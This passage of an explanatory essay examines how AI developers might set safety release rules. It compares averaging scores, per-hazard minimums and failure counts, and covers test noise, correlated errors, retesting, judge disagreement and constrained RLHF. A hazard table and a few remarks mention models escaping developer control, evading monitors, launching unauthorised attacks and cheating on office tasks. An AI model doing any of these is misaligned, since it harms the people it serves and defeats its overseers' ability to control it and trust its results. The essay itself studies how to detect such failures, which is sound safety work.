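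*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that studies of weapons and cyberattacks typically compare people using the model with a group using internet search. Search results now often include AI-written answers, so an ordinary search no longer shows what people could do without AI. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* gives 2023-level technology as an example of a baseline without modern AI, and finds that developers' policies are inconsistent about which baseline they refer to.

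Some hazards have no such baseline. For example, the risk that a model will escape its developer's control does not exist without the model.

### Minimums from other models

A company can also compare its model with one that is already available. The argument is that a model adds little risk if it only offers what people can already get cheaply. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies this argument to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. It adds that a comparison at release doesn't show how much harm the model could do later, because users can retrain it and weaken its safeguards.

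But a limit set this way moves whenever the reference model changes. Suppose each new model may be up to 10% riskier than the last. After ten releases, a jailbreak rate of 2% could have risen to 5.2%, even though every model passed. If the reference is instead the safest available model, the limit becomes stricter as safer models appear, and a model that passed last year may fail this year without having changed. European transport regulators use a similar rule, which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art.

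Competitors' models are a particularly weak reference point. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that, as of October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred in some form to comparisons with competitors. A company might, for example, lower its own protections if a rival releases an equally capable model with weaker ones. Williams and colleagues point out that the company would first have to know how capable and well protected the rival's model is, when it may struggle to measure its own.

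Even with perfect information, the argument works only for some hazards. An attacker who can already jailbreak a rival's model gains little from being able to jailbreak a second. But if a chatbot gives harmful health advice, the number of victims grows with the number of users, so a second unsafe chatbot adds harm. People may also be able to combine two models to do something neither could do alone. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes a further danger, in which each company behaves recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to.

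Comparing models is still useful if the reference stays fixed. A company that grades against a reference model, as AILuminate does, could keep the same one for years and check whether the harm it caused in use was acceptable. The company would still have to decide how much harm is tolerable, but it could base that decision on real experience.

### Minimums from expert judgement

Examination boards have to set pass marks without knowing exactly how much harm a weak candidate would do. In one common procedure, named after the American psychologist William Angoff, experts imagine a candidate who is only just good enough to pass. For each question, they estimate the chance that this candidate would answer correctly, and the average of the estimates becomes the pass mark.

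An AI company could ask experts to imagine a model that is only just safe enough to release. If they think it would respond safely to three prompts with probabilities of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.60, the minimum for that test is the average as a percentage, 83. Harder prompts get a lower minimum this way, whereas setting the same minimum for every test, such as 90, ignores differences in difficulty.

The procedure works for medical examinations partly because examiners have seen what many borderline new doctors do. No one has comparable experience of models that are barely safe enough on requests about biological weapons. Experts would also be wrong to accept 0.60 on a catastrophic request simply because it is difficult for current models. Difficulty is a good reason to accept a lower score from a student, but it doesn't make the request less dangerous. The procedure is therefore better suited to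 hazards such as bad medical advice, where specialists have seen the consequences of similar mistakes.

Whichever method a company uses, it can add a safety margin for uncertainty, as the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI expects.

### Reasons for choosing k

Alkire and Foster give several reasons for choosing a particular count cutoff, k, including a practical one. A government can pick the k that labels about 10% of people poor, or as many as its budget can cover. An AI company isn't rationing help, and if it picks k so that a reasonable number of models pass, it is fitting the standard to the models.

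Another reason for a higher k is evidence about what people value. Alkire and Foster suggest a k of two or more if people who have six of the things measured tend not to care about the seventh. For a release rule, it would be better to drop the unimportant hazard or lower its minimum, because a higher k would also excuse failures on the important hazards.

They also describe a case for k = 1. If each deprivation were a terrible human rights abuse and the data were highly reliable, a single deprivation would be enough to count a person as poor. They add that every human right is essential and has equal status, so no one can rank them and treat some as dispensable.

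Few AI hazards clearly meet both conditions. The judgements below are rough, and they draw on the evidence in earlier sections.

| Hazard | Would one failure be grave? | Are the data reliable? |
|---|---|---|
| Help with biological or chemical weapons | Yes | Fairly, for known jailbreaks; less so for the model's ability |
| Critical ability in cyberattacks | Yes | Partly; OpenAI needed further tests to reach a firm conclusion on Astra |
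| Unauthorised attacks by agents | Yes | No; two tests ranked Astra and Sol in opposite orders |
| Evading monitors | Yes | No; results from instructed evasion may not carry over to ordinary use |
| Cheating on office tasks | Usually not | Fairly, because testers can run many tasks |
| Social bias in answers | Depends on the use | Fairly |

Help with weapons comes closest, because testers can repeat known jailbreaks thousands of times and measure the success rate precisely. They still can't be sure that an attacker won't find a better jailbreak. Undiscovered attacks can only make the model less safe than its score, so a failure on this test is more trustworthy than a pass, which strengthens the case for k = 1.

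There is no agreed standard for "highly reliable" either. When an AI model grades the answers, evaluators often judge its agreement with other graders on a scale where anything above 0.61 counts as "substantial". *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) objects that the scale came from behavioural research with human raters and has no special authority for AI.

When a hazard is grave but hard to measure, the company should repeat the doubtful test or build a new one rather than raise k. Raising k would allow real failures as well as false ones on every hazard, including those with good data. Hazards where a single failure isn't grave lack the equal status that Alkire and Foster's example requires, and for them a cutoff of two or three can be reasonable alongside a veto for the worst hazards.

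### Testing every value of k

Since any single k is open to dispute, Alkire and Foster recommend checking whether a comparison holds for all of them. Let H(k) be the share of people with at least k deprivations, out of d dimensions with equal weights. M0 at a given k is then

M0(k) = [k × H(k) + H(k+1) + … + H(d)] / d.

Every headcount in this formula has a positive multiplier, so if one group's headcount is no higher than another's at every k, its M0 can't be higher at any k either. This is the most useful part of their Theorem 2. In the theorem, having a headcount that is no higher at any k and lower at some is equivalent to first-order stochastic dominance in the number of dimensions where people are not deprived.

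The reverse doesn't hold, because a group can have a lower M0 at every k without having a lower headcount at every k. Suppose there are two dimensions. In the first group, 50% of people have at least one deprivation and 10% have both. In the second, the figures are 40% and 30%. The first group has the lower M0 at both cutoffs (0.30 against 0.35 at k = 1, and 0.10 against 0.30 at k = 2) but the higher headcount at k = 1. M0 can therefore settle some comparisons that H can't. A lower M0 at every k does imply second-order dominance, a weaker condition that compares cumulative totals starting with the most deprived people.

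For American adults in 2004, M0 had the following values.

| Count cutoff | Hispanic | African-American | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3031 | 0.1931 | 0.1019 |
| 2 | 0.2287 | 0.1217 | 0.0496 |
| 3 | 0.1012 | 0.0489 | 0.0151 |
| 4 | 0.0141 | 0.0056 | 0.0014 |

The ranking is the same in every row, and Alkire and Foster report that it is also the same by headcount. But the amount of poverty falls sharply as k rises. Working backwards from the formula gives the share of Hispanic adults who are poor as about 68% at k = 1, 39% at k = 2, 13% at k = 3 and 1.4% at k = 4.

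A stable ranking can show which group is poorer, but a release decision depends on whether a model's failure count reaches the cutoff k. A model with three failures is blocked at k = 1, 2 or 3 and released at any higher value. The verdict is the same for every k only if the model fails nothing or fails everything. The theorem also holds the minimums and weights fixed, so it doesn't resolve disputes about them.

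### Whether counting is less arbitrary than weighting

Economists have tested the other choices by changing them one at a time. *Estimating multidimensional poverty under incomplete data in North Macedonia* does this for an index under which 5.01% of households count as poor.

| What changed | Range tried | Households counted as poor |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the geographic indicators | 1/3 to 2/3 | 2.59% to 9.49% |
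| Distance limits | 50% longer to 50% shorter | 2.26% to 13.17% |
| Indicators | each of the 13 dropped in turn | 3.20% to 10.43% |
| Count cutoff | 0.50 to 0.20 | 0.37% to 21.15% |

Counting households exactly at the cutoff as poor raised measured poverty from 5.01% to 6.77%. Dropping the indicator for distance to a hospital roughly doubled the original figure, to 10.43%, because its weight shifted to more common deprivations. An AI company could likewise make its rule stricter by accident if it drops a test and shifts the weight to tests that models fail more often.

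The ranking of municipalities was much steadier. Its correlation with the original ranking was at least 0.93 for every change in weights, distance limits or indicators, although as few as six of the ten poorest municipalities stayed in the bottom ten. The researchers also had to assume how deprivations overlapped, because they couldn't link the data for individual households. Without that assumption, the headcount could be anywhere from 2.01% to 17.44%, a wider range than any change produced except changes to the count cutoff.

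The ranges aren't equally wide, so the table can't show which choice matters most. But it does show that the objection critics such as Ravallion make to weights also applies to counting. Moving the minimums changed the result at least as much as moving the weights did, and a weighted count needs both. Once the scores are on a common scale, an average over n hazards requires n choices, which are n − 1 free weights and a pass mark. The any-failure rule also requires n choices, one minimum for each hazard. A weighted count requires 2n choices, which are n minimums, n − 1 weights and the count cutoff k.

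The any-failure rule lets people debate each hazard's minimum separately, which is a better defence of the rule than the number of choices it requires. Specialists in biological weapons can debate the minimum for that hazard using evidence about it, whereas setting a weight requires comparing it with cheating or social bias. Minimums still involve some comparison, since a company that tolerates a certain risk of mass death and a certain amount of lost money has implicitly compared them. Alkire and Foster call any specific minimum somewhat arbitrary, however well grounded, and recommend trying nearby values.

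This check is simple when every test has the same minimum, because a model passes if its kth-lowest score reaches that minimum. Of the six models with HELM scores, the company releases only GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 under the any-failure rule at any minimum from 0.67 to 0.92, so choosing between 0.80 and 0.90 makes no difference. If it averages the scores, it releases the same two at any pass mark from 0.92 to 0.97. That range is narrower mainly because a 26-point gap on one of five tests changes the average by only about five points. With k = 2, the company releases all six models at a minimum of 0.92 but only GPT-5 at 0.97, and a change of one or two points above 0.92 can decide whether a model is released.

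## How test error affects each rule

A company's decision to release a model can depend on a difference of one or two points, and most safety tests are not that precise. Each test uses a limited number of prompts or tasks, and a model's responses vary from run to run, so testing the same model twice usually gives two different scores. Suppose the random error in each score has a standard deviation of five points, so that about two thirds of scores fall within five points of the model's true score.

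If the errors on different hazards are independent, they partly cancel in an average because some scores come out too high and others too low. The standard deviation of an equal-weight average over n hazards is 5/√n points, or about 1.6 points for ten hazards. Under the any-failure rule, a lucky score on one hazard can't offset an unlucky score on another, and each extra test adds another chance that the model is blocked by an unlucky score.

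### Ten noisy tests

Suppose every minimum is 70 and a safe model has a true score of 78.2 on each of ten hazards. It passes each test with probability 0.95, so it passes all ten with probability 0.95¹⁰, or 0.60. The any-failure rule (k = 1) blocks it 40% of the time. The chance of exactly one failure is 10 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹, or 0.32, so a rule that blocks models with two or more failures (k = 2) blocks it only about 9% of the time.

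A second model is the same except that its true score on one hazard is 63.6, a flaw that the test detects 90% of the time. With k = 1, the company releases this model only if it passes all ten tests, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.95⁹, or about 0.06. With k = 2, the company usually releases it even when the test detects the flaw, because the model usually passes the other nine tests.

| Rule | Blocks the safe model | Blocks the unsafe model |
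|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 40% | 94% |
| k = 2 | 9% | 34% |
| k = 3 | 1% | 6% |
| Average of at least 70 | almost never | almost never |
| Average of at least 76.1 | 9% | 34% |
| Average of at least 77.8 | 39% | 74% |

An average with a pass mark of 76.1 does as well as k = 2 here, and better if the flaw is deeper. If the unsafe score is 40 instead of 63.6, the average blocks the model 86% of the time, while k = 2 blocks it only 37% of the time. But the average does this well only because the pass mark is just below the safe model's average. If the unsafe model scored 95 on the other nine hazards, it would always pass the averaging rule.

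The 40% rate of false blocks applies to models close to their minimums. The any-failure rule would block the safe model 21% of the time if its true scores were 80, and 1% of the time if they were 85. Running four times as many trials would also help, because it would halve the random error. The any-failure rule would then block the original safe model 0.5% of the time and the unsafe one 99.5% of the time.

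Without better tests, the choice between k = 1 and k = 2 depends on how much worse a false release is than a false block. If one candidate model in ten has a flaw like this, then among 100 candidates, k = 1 blocks about 28 more safe models than k = 2 and releases about six fewer unsafe ones, so it is the better rule if a false release is at least five times as bad as a false block. If only one model in a hundred has the flaw, a false release has to be at least about 52 times as bad. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) describes a regulator who considers an unsafe deployment a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay. That regulator should choose k = 1 in both cases.

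### Errors that tests share

Errors on different hazards are often correlated. For example, a program that grades every test too harshly lowers all the scores. The next table shows the results for the two models if each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5.

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| k = 1 blocks the safe model | 40% | 25% |
| k = 2 blocks the safe model | 9% | 11% |
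| k = 1 blocks the unsafe model | 94% | 90% |
| k = 2 blocks the unsafe model | 34% | 23% |
| Standard deviation of the average | 1.6 points | 3.7 points |

When tests share errors, the safe model passes all of them more often, but when it fails one, it is more likely to fail others. Averaging loses much of its advantage, because adding more hazards cannot bring the average's standard deviation below 3.5 points.

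Adding tests of the same requirement also helps much less when their errors are correlated. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (2026) calculates how many tests a model must pass for 99% of the models that pass them all to be good. With independent errors, eight tests are enough, and 66% of good models pass them all. With a correlation of 0.5, it takes 5,182 tests, and fewer than 10% of good models pass them all. A bad model that passes one test by luck is then likely to pass the next, so each further pass proves little, while good models still have thousands of chances to fail. These figures are calculated from chosen values rather than real release decisions, but they suggest that a company would benefit more from removing a shared source of error than from adding tests that share it.

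### Who gets the benefit of the doubt

When tests are noisy, a company can either block a model only if the evidence shows that it is below a minimum, or release it only if the evidence shows that it is above every minimum. The second policy is much stricter. If a model's true score on a hazard is below 70, keeping its chance of passing that test to 5% means requiring a score of about 78.2. The safe model, whose true scores are 78.2, would then pass each test half the time and all ten about once in a thousand attempts. It would need true scores of about 86.4 to get back to a 60% chance of passing all ten.

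When there are many tests, each one often has to meet a stricter standard. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) explains why. A useless drug with a 2.5% chance of appearing to work on each of ten independent outcomes has a 22% chance of appearing to work on at least one. A company that could claim success on any single outcome would have to correct for this.

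A buyer who requires a product to pass every test doesn't need to correct for the number of tests. Berger (1980) proved this in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* for goods that must meet several standards, such as upholstery fabric with nine standards for properties like strength and colourfastness. Unacceptable fabric falls short of at least one standard, so the buyer can accept it by mistake only if it passes the test for that standard. If each test wrongly passes bad fabric at most 5% of the time, the buyer wrongly accepts it at most 5% of the time, however the test results are correlated. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test, because the fabric is bad if it fails any standard (a union) and good only if it meets them all (an intersection).

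Berger also showed that the risk is greatest when one quality just misses its standard and all the others are excellent. In the example with ten hazards, the test misses the unsafe one 10% of the time, and k = 1 releases the model 6% of the time. If the other nine scores were so high that they never produced a failure, the release rate would rise to 10% but no further. Only the any-failure rule has Berger's guarantee. With k = 2, the company would release that model every time, because it could never have more than one failure.

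*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) uses the same reasoning for software experiments. In an A/B test, a company gives some users a new version of its product and compares them with the rest. The paper concludes that the individual tests need no correction if the company must show that the new version is acceptably close to the old one, or better, on every metric.

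Requiring a product to pass every test makes it harder for good products to pass. The FDA describes one approach to testing migraine drugs in which a drug has to relieve both the pain and the patient's most bothersome other symptom. If a trial has an 80% chance of detecting each effect and the two are independent, it has a 64% chance of detecting both. If a safe AI model had an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent hazard tests, it would have an 11% chance of passing them all. Raising that to 80% would require about a 98% chance on each test. The FDA recommends larger trials to make up for the loss, and careful thought before requiring more than two such outcomes.

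Some statisticians would loosen the individual tests instead. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) notes that researchers may raise the permitted error on each test to make up for lost power. The FDA rejects even a small increase, from 5% to 6% or 7%, because each outcome is critical in its own right. The FDA's position suits grave AI hazards better, because raising the permitted error from 5% to 10% would double the worst-case chance of a false release, whereas running more trials reduces false blocks without raising that chance.

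The FDA also accepts combined outcomes in some trials, such as the first occurrence of a heart attack, stroke or death. It warns that these can mislead if the events differ greatly in importance, because a drug might prevent the mildest event while making the most serious one more common. Some arthritis trials use a mixed rule, counting a patient as improved only if two specific features of the disease improve along with at least three of five others. This is close to requiring a model to pass on two particular hazards and counting its failures on the rest.

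### Proving that a harm is rare

A model may produce no harmful responses when tested for grave hazards. If its true rate of harmful responses is p, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, which is the highest rate reasonably consistent with a clean result. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who reported operations without complications. A surgeon with 100 clean operations can rule out a complication rate above 3%, but not a rate of 2%.

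Kaur applies the same formula to AI. Ruling out a failure rate above 0.1% takes 2,995 trials without a failure. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so a clean result on it rules out only rates above 0.57%. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would get a clean result on AdvBench 59% of the time.

By Berger's argument, each of ten hazards needs about 3,000 clean trials, with no correction for the number of hazards. But a model that gives a harmful response once in 10,000 trials, a tenth of the limit, would probably fail this standard. It has a 74% chance of a clean result on any one hazard but only a 5% chance on all ten. The company can fix this by running more trials and allowing a few harmful responses.

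| Harmful responses allowed per hazard | Trials needed per hazard | Chance that this model passes one hazard | Chance that it passes all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 74% | 5% |
| 1 | 4,700 | 92% | 42% |
| 3 | 7,800 | 99% | 92% |

Every row gives the same protection, since a model with a rate above 0.1% has at most about a 5% chance of passing.

A company that adds up harms needs fewer trials because it has to prove less. If ten hazards each have 300 clean trials, the limit for their total rate is 1%, because if the true rates added up to 1%, all 3,000 trials would be clean only 5% of the time. Using the formula on each hazard separately gives ten limits of 1%, which add up to 10%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several of these bounds compounds their pessimism in this way. The company that adds up harms can therefore establish a total below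 1% with 3,000 trials, although a single hazard could still account for nearly all of that 1%. A company that counts failures needs 30,000 trials to establish that each hazard is below 0.1%.

These figures assume independent trials, but test prompts are often variations on a few templates. According to Kaur, if prompts come in families of 25 and responses within a family have a correlation of only 0.1, the effective number of trials is about 29% of the actual number, so 3,000 prompts would count as fewer than 900 independent ones. If an expert tries a hundred attacks and bases each on the results of the last, they count as one trial.

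Skilled attacks can still provide stronger evidence than a long list of prompts. Suppose a red-teaming campaign would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. Kaur calculates that one failed campaign would then be as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts used to decide whether the harm rate is 0.1% or 0.05%. The company would have to measure the 90% by running the campaign against a model known to be unsafe, and Kaur finds that almost no laboratory reports such a measurement. For very rare harms, this kind of evidence may be the only option. If the rate in question is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean prompts would not halve the odds that the model has that rate rather than half of it.

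### Second and third attempts

A company whose model fails may want to run the tests again. If the safe model has a 60% chance of passing all ten tests in one round, allowing three rounds and releasing it after any successful one raises its chance of release to 1 − 0.40³, or 94%. The unsafe model's chance rises from 6% to 18%. If the company repeats only the tests that the model failed, up to three attempts each, the safe model almost always passes, but the unsafe model's chance rises to 27%.

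Averaging the three scores on each hazard is a better use of the same tests. The any-failure rule would then block the safe model about 2% of the time and release the unsafe one about 1% of the time. Taking the best score instead makes random error favor the model, whether or not the developer intends it.

Medical schools have the same problem. Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger (2015), in *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components*, studied an assessment at Heidelberg in which students had to pass two written exams and a practical one. They used 147 students' scores to estimate how often this rule gave the wrong result.

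| | One attempt at each exam | Up to three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified students who fail | 82% | 47% |
| Qualified students who fail | 3.5% | 0.2% |

The estimates assume that students learn nothing between attempts. That is unlikely, but the same assumption is accurate for a company that retests an unchanged model. Even with one attempt, only 36% of the students who failed were really unqualified, because only 2.3% of all students were unqualified. Similarly, a company whose models are nearly all safe should expect most of the models it blocks to be safe.

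Möltner and colleagues suggest a first exam with a high pass mark, then a second exam for students who miss it, with questions chosen to distinguish between those near the borderline. An AI company could similarly release a model after the first round of tests only if it clearly passes, and otherwise design a more precise test for the hazards where the result was unclear.

### What examiners found about averages

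Yocarini (2019), in *Testing in Higher Education*, compared averaging university students' grades with requiring a minimum grade in every course. The study simulated students with eight or twelve courses, based on real grades from first-year psychology students in Rotterdam. Grades ran from 1 to 10. A student counted as qualified if they would have passed under the same rule with error-free grades.

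| Rule | Qualified students who fail | Unqualified students who pass | All wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 6.0 | 3% | 55% | 14% |
| Average of 6.0, no grade below 4.0 | 12% | 41% | 18% |
| Average of 6.0, no grade below 5.0 | 25% | 29% | 25% |
| At least 6.0 in every course | 37% | 14% | 17% |

Averaging rarely failed a qualified student but passed more than half of the unqualified ones, partly because of resits. Averaging and requiring 6.0 in every course led to a similar total number of wrong decisions, so the choice between them depends mainly on which kind of mistake is worse. Unreliable exams mostly had a larger effect on the total errors of rules that use an average than on those of rules that require a pass in every course, although Yocarini had expected the opposite.

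The definition of a qualified student differs between rows. Under the first rule, a student with one true grade of 3.0 and otherwise excellent grades counts as qualified, so passing them is not an error. The figures therefore measure how reliably each rule gives its intended verdict, but not whether that verdict is right.

There is also a theoretical argument for letting high scores partly make up for low ones. Yocarini reports that the psychometrician Frederic Lord showed in 1962 that separate cutoffs are not the best rule for noisy scores, even if a student needs to reach a minimum in every subject. This is because the decision should depend on the probability that all the true scores are high enough. If the hazards are independent, this is the product of the probabilities for each hazard.

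Suppose the minimum is 70, the error is five points and nothing else is known about the model. A score of 76 means an 88% chance that the true score is at least 70. A company that requires an 85% probability that all ten true scores meet the minimum could release a model with one score of 76 and nine near 100. It would block a model with 76 on all ten hazards, because multiplying the ten probabilities gives only 29%. The nine high scores help the first model only by removing doubt about those hazards. A score of 69 leaves a 42% chance on that hazard, and since the product can't exceed its smallest factor, the company would block the model whatever its other scores.

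### Errors that more trials do not remove

The calculations so far treat error as random, but a test can also be wrong in the same way every time. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) separated five safety benchmarks into their prompts and their scorers. A scorer is an AI judge with its instructions and its threshold for calling a response unsafe. They gave every set of prompts to 13 open models and had all five scorers grade the same responses.

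The choice of scorer affected a model's rate of unsafe responses more than the choice of prompts did. The median standard deviation of that rate was 15.5 percentage points when the researchers changed the scorer and 9.9 points when they changed the prompts. The scorer had the larger effect for eight of the 13 models, but the researchers call the result suggestive because the sample was small.

Scorers can disagree widely about the same responses. For one set of prompts from the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark, the benchmark's own scorer judged 97% of the responses unsafe, while four others judged 45%, 35%, 29% and 12% unsafe. These results correspond to safety scores of 3, 55, 65, 71 and 88. With a minimum of 70, the same responses pass under two scorers and fail under three. Using 3,000 prompts would reduce the random error to less than one point but would not reduce the disagreement between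 scorers.

If a company uses one scorer for every hazard, the scorer's harshness or leniency affects all the scores and does not cancel in an average. If it uses a different scorer for each hazard, the differences partly cancel in an average, but under the any-failure rule the harshest scorer may decide the result. A minimum makes sense only for a particular scorer, so the company should choose the scorer before setting the minimum and check it against expert judgements of responses from current models.

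Some hazards are harder to score consistently than others. Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared how different benchmarks ranked models and found an average correlation of 0.84 for fraud but only 0.29 for privacy. Within a single benchmark, the privacy ranking correlated at 0.69 with the rankings for other harms. The choice of benchmark therefore affected the privacy results more than the choice of hazard did, and a model that fails one privacy test could easily pass another.

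The test prompts can also differ from what users ask. Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so the benchmarks may still resemble real attacks. But the 3/n formula applies only to requests like those in the test. For example, 3,000 English trials without a failure provide no upper bound on how often the model gives harmful help in Swahili.

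## Training against an average and training against limits

A company also has to choose between averaging and minimums when it decides what to reward in training. Many language models go through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a second model called a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model so that its responses earn higher predicted rewards.

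Let R be the average reward for helpfulness and Cⱼ the rate at which responses cause harm j, so a lower Cⱼ is safer. A company that averages picks a fixed penalty λⱼ for each harm and trains the model to

maximise R − (λ₁C₁ + … + λₙCₙ).

A company that uses limits picks the highest rate dⱼ it will accept for each harm and trains the model to

maximise R, subject to C₁ ≤ d₁, …, Cₙ ≤ dₙ.

The fixed penalties, like the weights in an average, set how much harm a gain in helpfulness can offset, so a more helpful model may cause more harm. The limits work like minimums, because no gain in helpfulness can make up for a harm rate above its limit.

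### How a limit becomes a penalty

Training algorithms improve a model in small steps by raising a single number, so they can't apply a list of limits directly. The usual solution is the Lagrange method, which combines the reward and the limits into

L = R − λ₁(C₁ − d₁) − … − λₙ(Cₙ − dₙ).

In each round, the model responds to a batch of prompts, and the algorithm adjusts the model to raise L, using the current penalties. The algorithm then raises the penalty for each harm whose rate is over its limit and lowers the penalty for each harm whose rate is under, but never below zero.

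Suppose the limit is 2% and the penalty changes by one for each percentage point over or under it.

| Round | Harm rate | Distance from the limit | New penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 4 over | 4 |
| 2 | 4% | 2 over | 6 |
| 3 | 2% | 0 | 6 |
| 4 | 1% | 1 under | 5 |
| 5 | 1% | 1 under | 4 |

If the harm rate stayed at 1%, the penalty would reach zero after four more rounds, and this harm would then have no effect on training unless the rate rose above 2% again. More often, the harm rate rises again as the penalty falls, and the penalty settles at the value that keeps the rate at the limit.

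Within a round, the penalties are fixed and the terms λⱼdⱼ don't depend on the model, so raising L is the same as raising a weighted sum. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows this for a method of updating the facts a model uses. Training against limits differs in that the weights change between rounds in response to the harm rates.

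Training against limits resembles counting failures because progress beyond a limit isn't rewarded. With a fixed penalty, cutting the harm rate from 1% to zero is rewarded as much as cutting it from 6% to 5%. The cut from 1% to zero isn't rewarded if training uses a limit of 2% and the penalty has already reached zero.

Training therefore tends to use up whatever a limit allows. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Safety Game*, proved this for a system that chooses among ready-made answers within a risk budget. If some answer adds both helpfulness and risk, and the most helpful choice would exceed the budget, every best choice within the budget uses all of it. If a company trained a model exactly to its ten release minimums, the model's true scores could end up right at all ten, and with noisy tests the any-failure rule would almost always block it.

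The training limits therefore need to be stricter than the release minimums. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh measure an answer's risk relative to a refusal, so if each risk score can be wrong by up to ε, the difference can be wrong by up to 2ε. They calculated that reducing the risk budget by 2ε keeps the true risk within the original budget.

### A balanced model that no weights choose

Fixed weights have a further weakness, which three models with two safety scores each are enough to prove.

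| | First hazard | Second hazard | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model E | 1 | 0 | w |
| Model F | 0 | 1 | 1 − w |
| Model G | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Here w is the weight of the first hazard and 1 − w the weight of the second. Because the weights add up to one, at least one of them is 0.5 or more, so either Model E or Model F beats Model G's 0.45 whatever the weights. With a minimum of 0.4 on each hazard, however, E and F each fail on one hazard and only G passes.

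This happens because G falls just short of the straight line between E and F. If G scored 0.55 on both hazards, any w between 0.45 and 0.55 would select it.

This proof applies to choosing from a list of finished models, but training is more complicated because a model can vary its behavior. A model that acted like E half the time and like F the other half would average 0.5 on each hazard. On average, it would meet both minimums and beat G, but every response would be terrible on one hazard.

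The Lagrange method wouldn't select G from these three either, because it follows a weighted sum in each round. It would swing between E and F as the penalties changed. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, point out that the method doesn't guarantee that the final model and penalties converge. It guarantees only that their averages over all the rounds do, under certain conditions. This is a problem because a company releases the final model. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses it for training with several minimums at once.

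### Safe RLHF

The best-known experiment with limits is *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023). Paid workers ranked responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labelled each response safe or harmful. A response was harmful if it posed a risk in any of 14 categories, such as self-harm and financial crime, which is an any-failure rule for a single response. The researchers then trained one model to predict helpfulness and another, the cost model, to predict harm, with positive scores for harmful responses and negative scores for safe ones.

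The researchers put Alpaca-7B, a small open model, through three rounds of training. The limit on the average cost was 0 in the first round and a stricter −3 in the other two. The workers labeled 53.08% of the original model's responses to the test prompts as harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's, and they also found the final model more helpful. The improvement can't all be attributed to the limit, because the researchers also attacked the model between rounds and added the successful attacks to the training prompts.

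A comparison with seven fixed penalties, ranging from 0.01 to 100, is a better test of the limit. Penalties of 5 or more, and of 0.5 or less, improved results on one goal but worsened them on the other. Penalties of 1 and 2 did better, but GPT-4, which judged the responses, still rated those from the model trained with a limit higher. The seven values were far apart, so a penalty between them, such as 1.5, might have done as well as the limit. Even so, the Lagrange method found a good penalty in one run, without a search.

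*SafeDojo* (2026), a paper on training models that control robots, adds the objection that fixed penalties don't enforce a boundary. Training can therefore continue to favor a high-reward action even if it breaks the safety limit.

Moskovitz and colleagues used limits for a different purpose, to keep a model from pushing imperfect rewards too high. They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, with one reward for matching the wording of a reference reply and another for matching its intent, such as asking a question. As either reward rose, the quality of the replies, measured by other automatic metrics, first improved and then declined. They therefore set a target for each reward near the point where the decline began, and trained the model to hit both targets while staying as close as possible to the original GPT-2.

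Training against limits beat training with fixed weights, even though the researchers had picked the best fixed weights from ten trial runs. It was also more stable when they trained for three times as long. Setting the targets 10% higher or lower made the results worse, so the method depends on choosing the limits well. The experiment used an old model and two rewards, neither of which measured safety, so it is evidence about the method rather than about preventing serious harm.

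### A limit on the average response

Dai and colleagues first wrote their limit as a rule for every response, then limited the average cost instead because the stricter rule was too hard to enforce with reinforcement learning. Most later work has kept the average limit, and *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses it as its standard test problem.

A limit on an average still lets safe responses offset harmful ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation" and gives the example of a model with two responses, with costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, which meets a limit of 0, but the second response is harmful. Dai and colleagues used one cost model for all 14 categories, so compensation can also happen between hazards. A model could meet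 the limit by becoming much safer on fraud while remaining harmful on self-harm. Preventing this would require a separate cost and limit for each hazard.

Peng and colleagues changed the penalty so that safe responses add nothing to it. A response with a cost of 5 still adds 5 to the total, but one with a cost of −10 adds 0 instead of subtracting 10. They compared this penalty with Safe RLHF on Llama 3.2-3B, another small model.

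| | Average cost | Safe responses (cost model) | Safe responses (GPT-4) | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% | |
| Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% | −1.20 |
| Peng and colleagues | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% | +0.16 |

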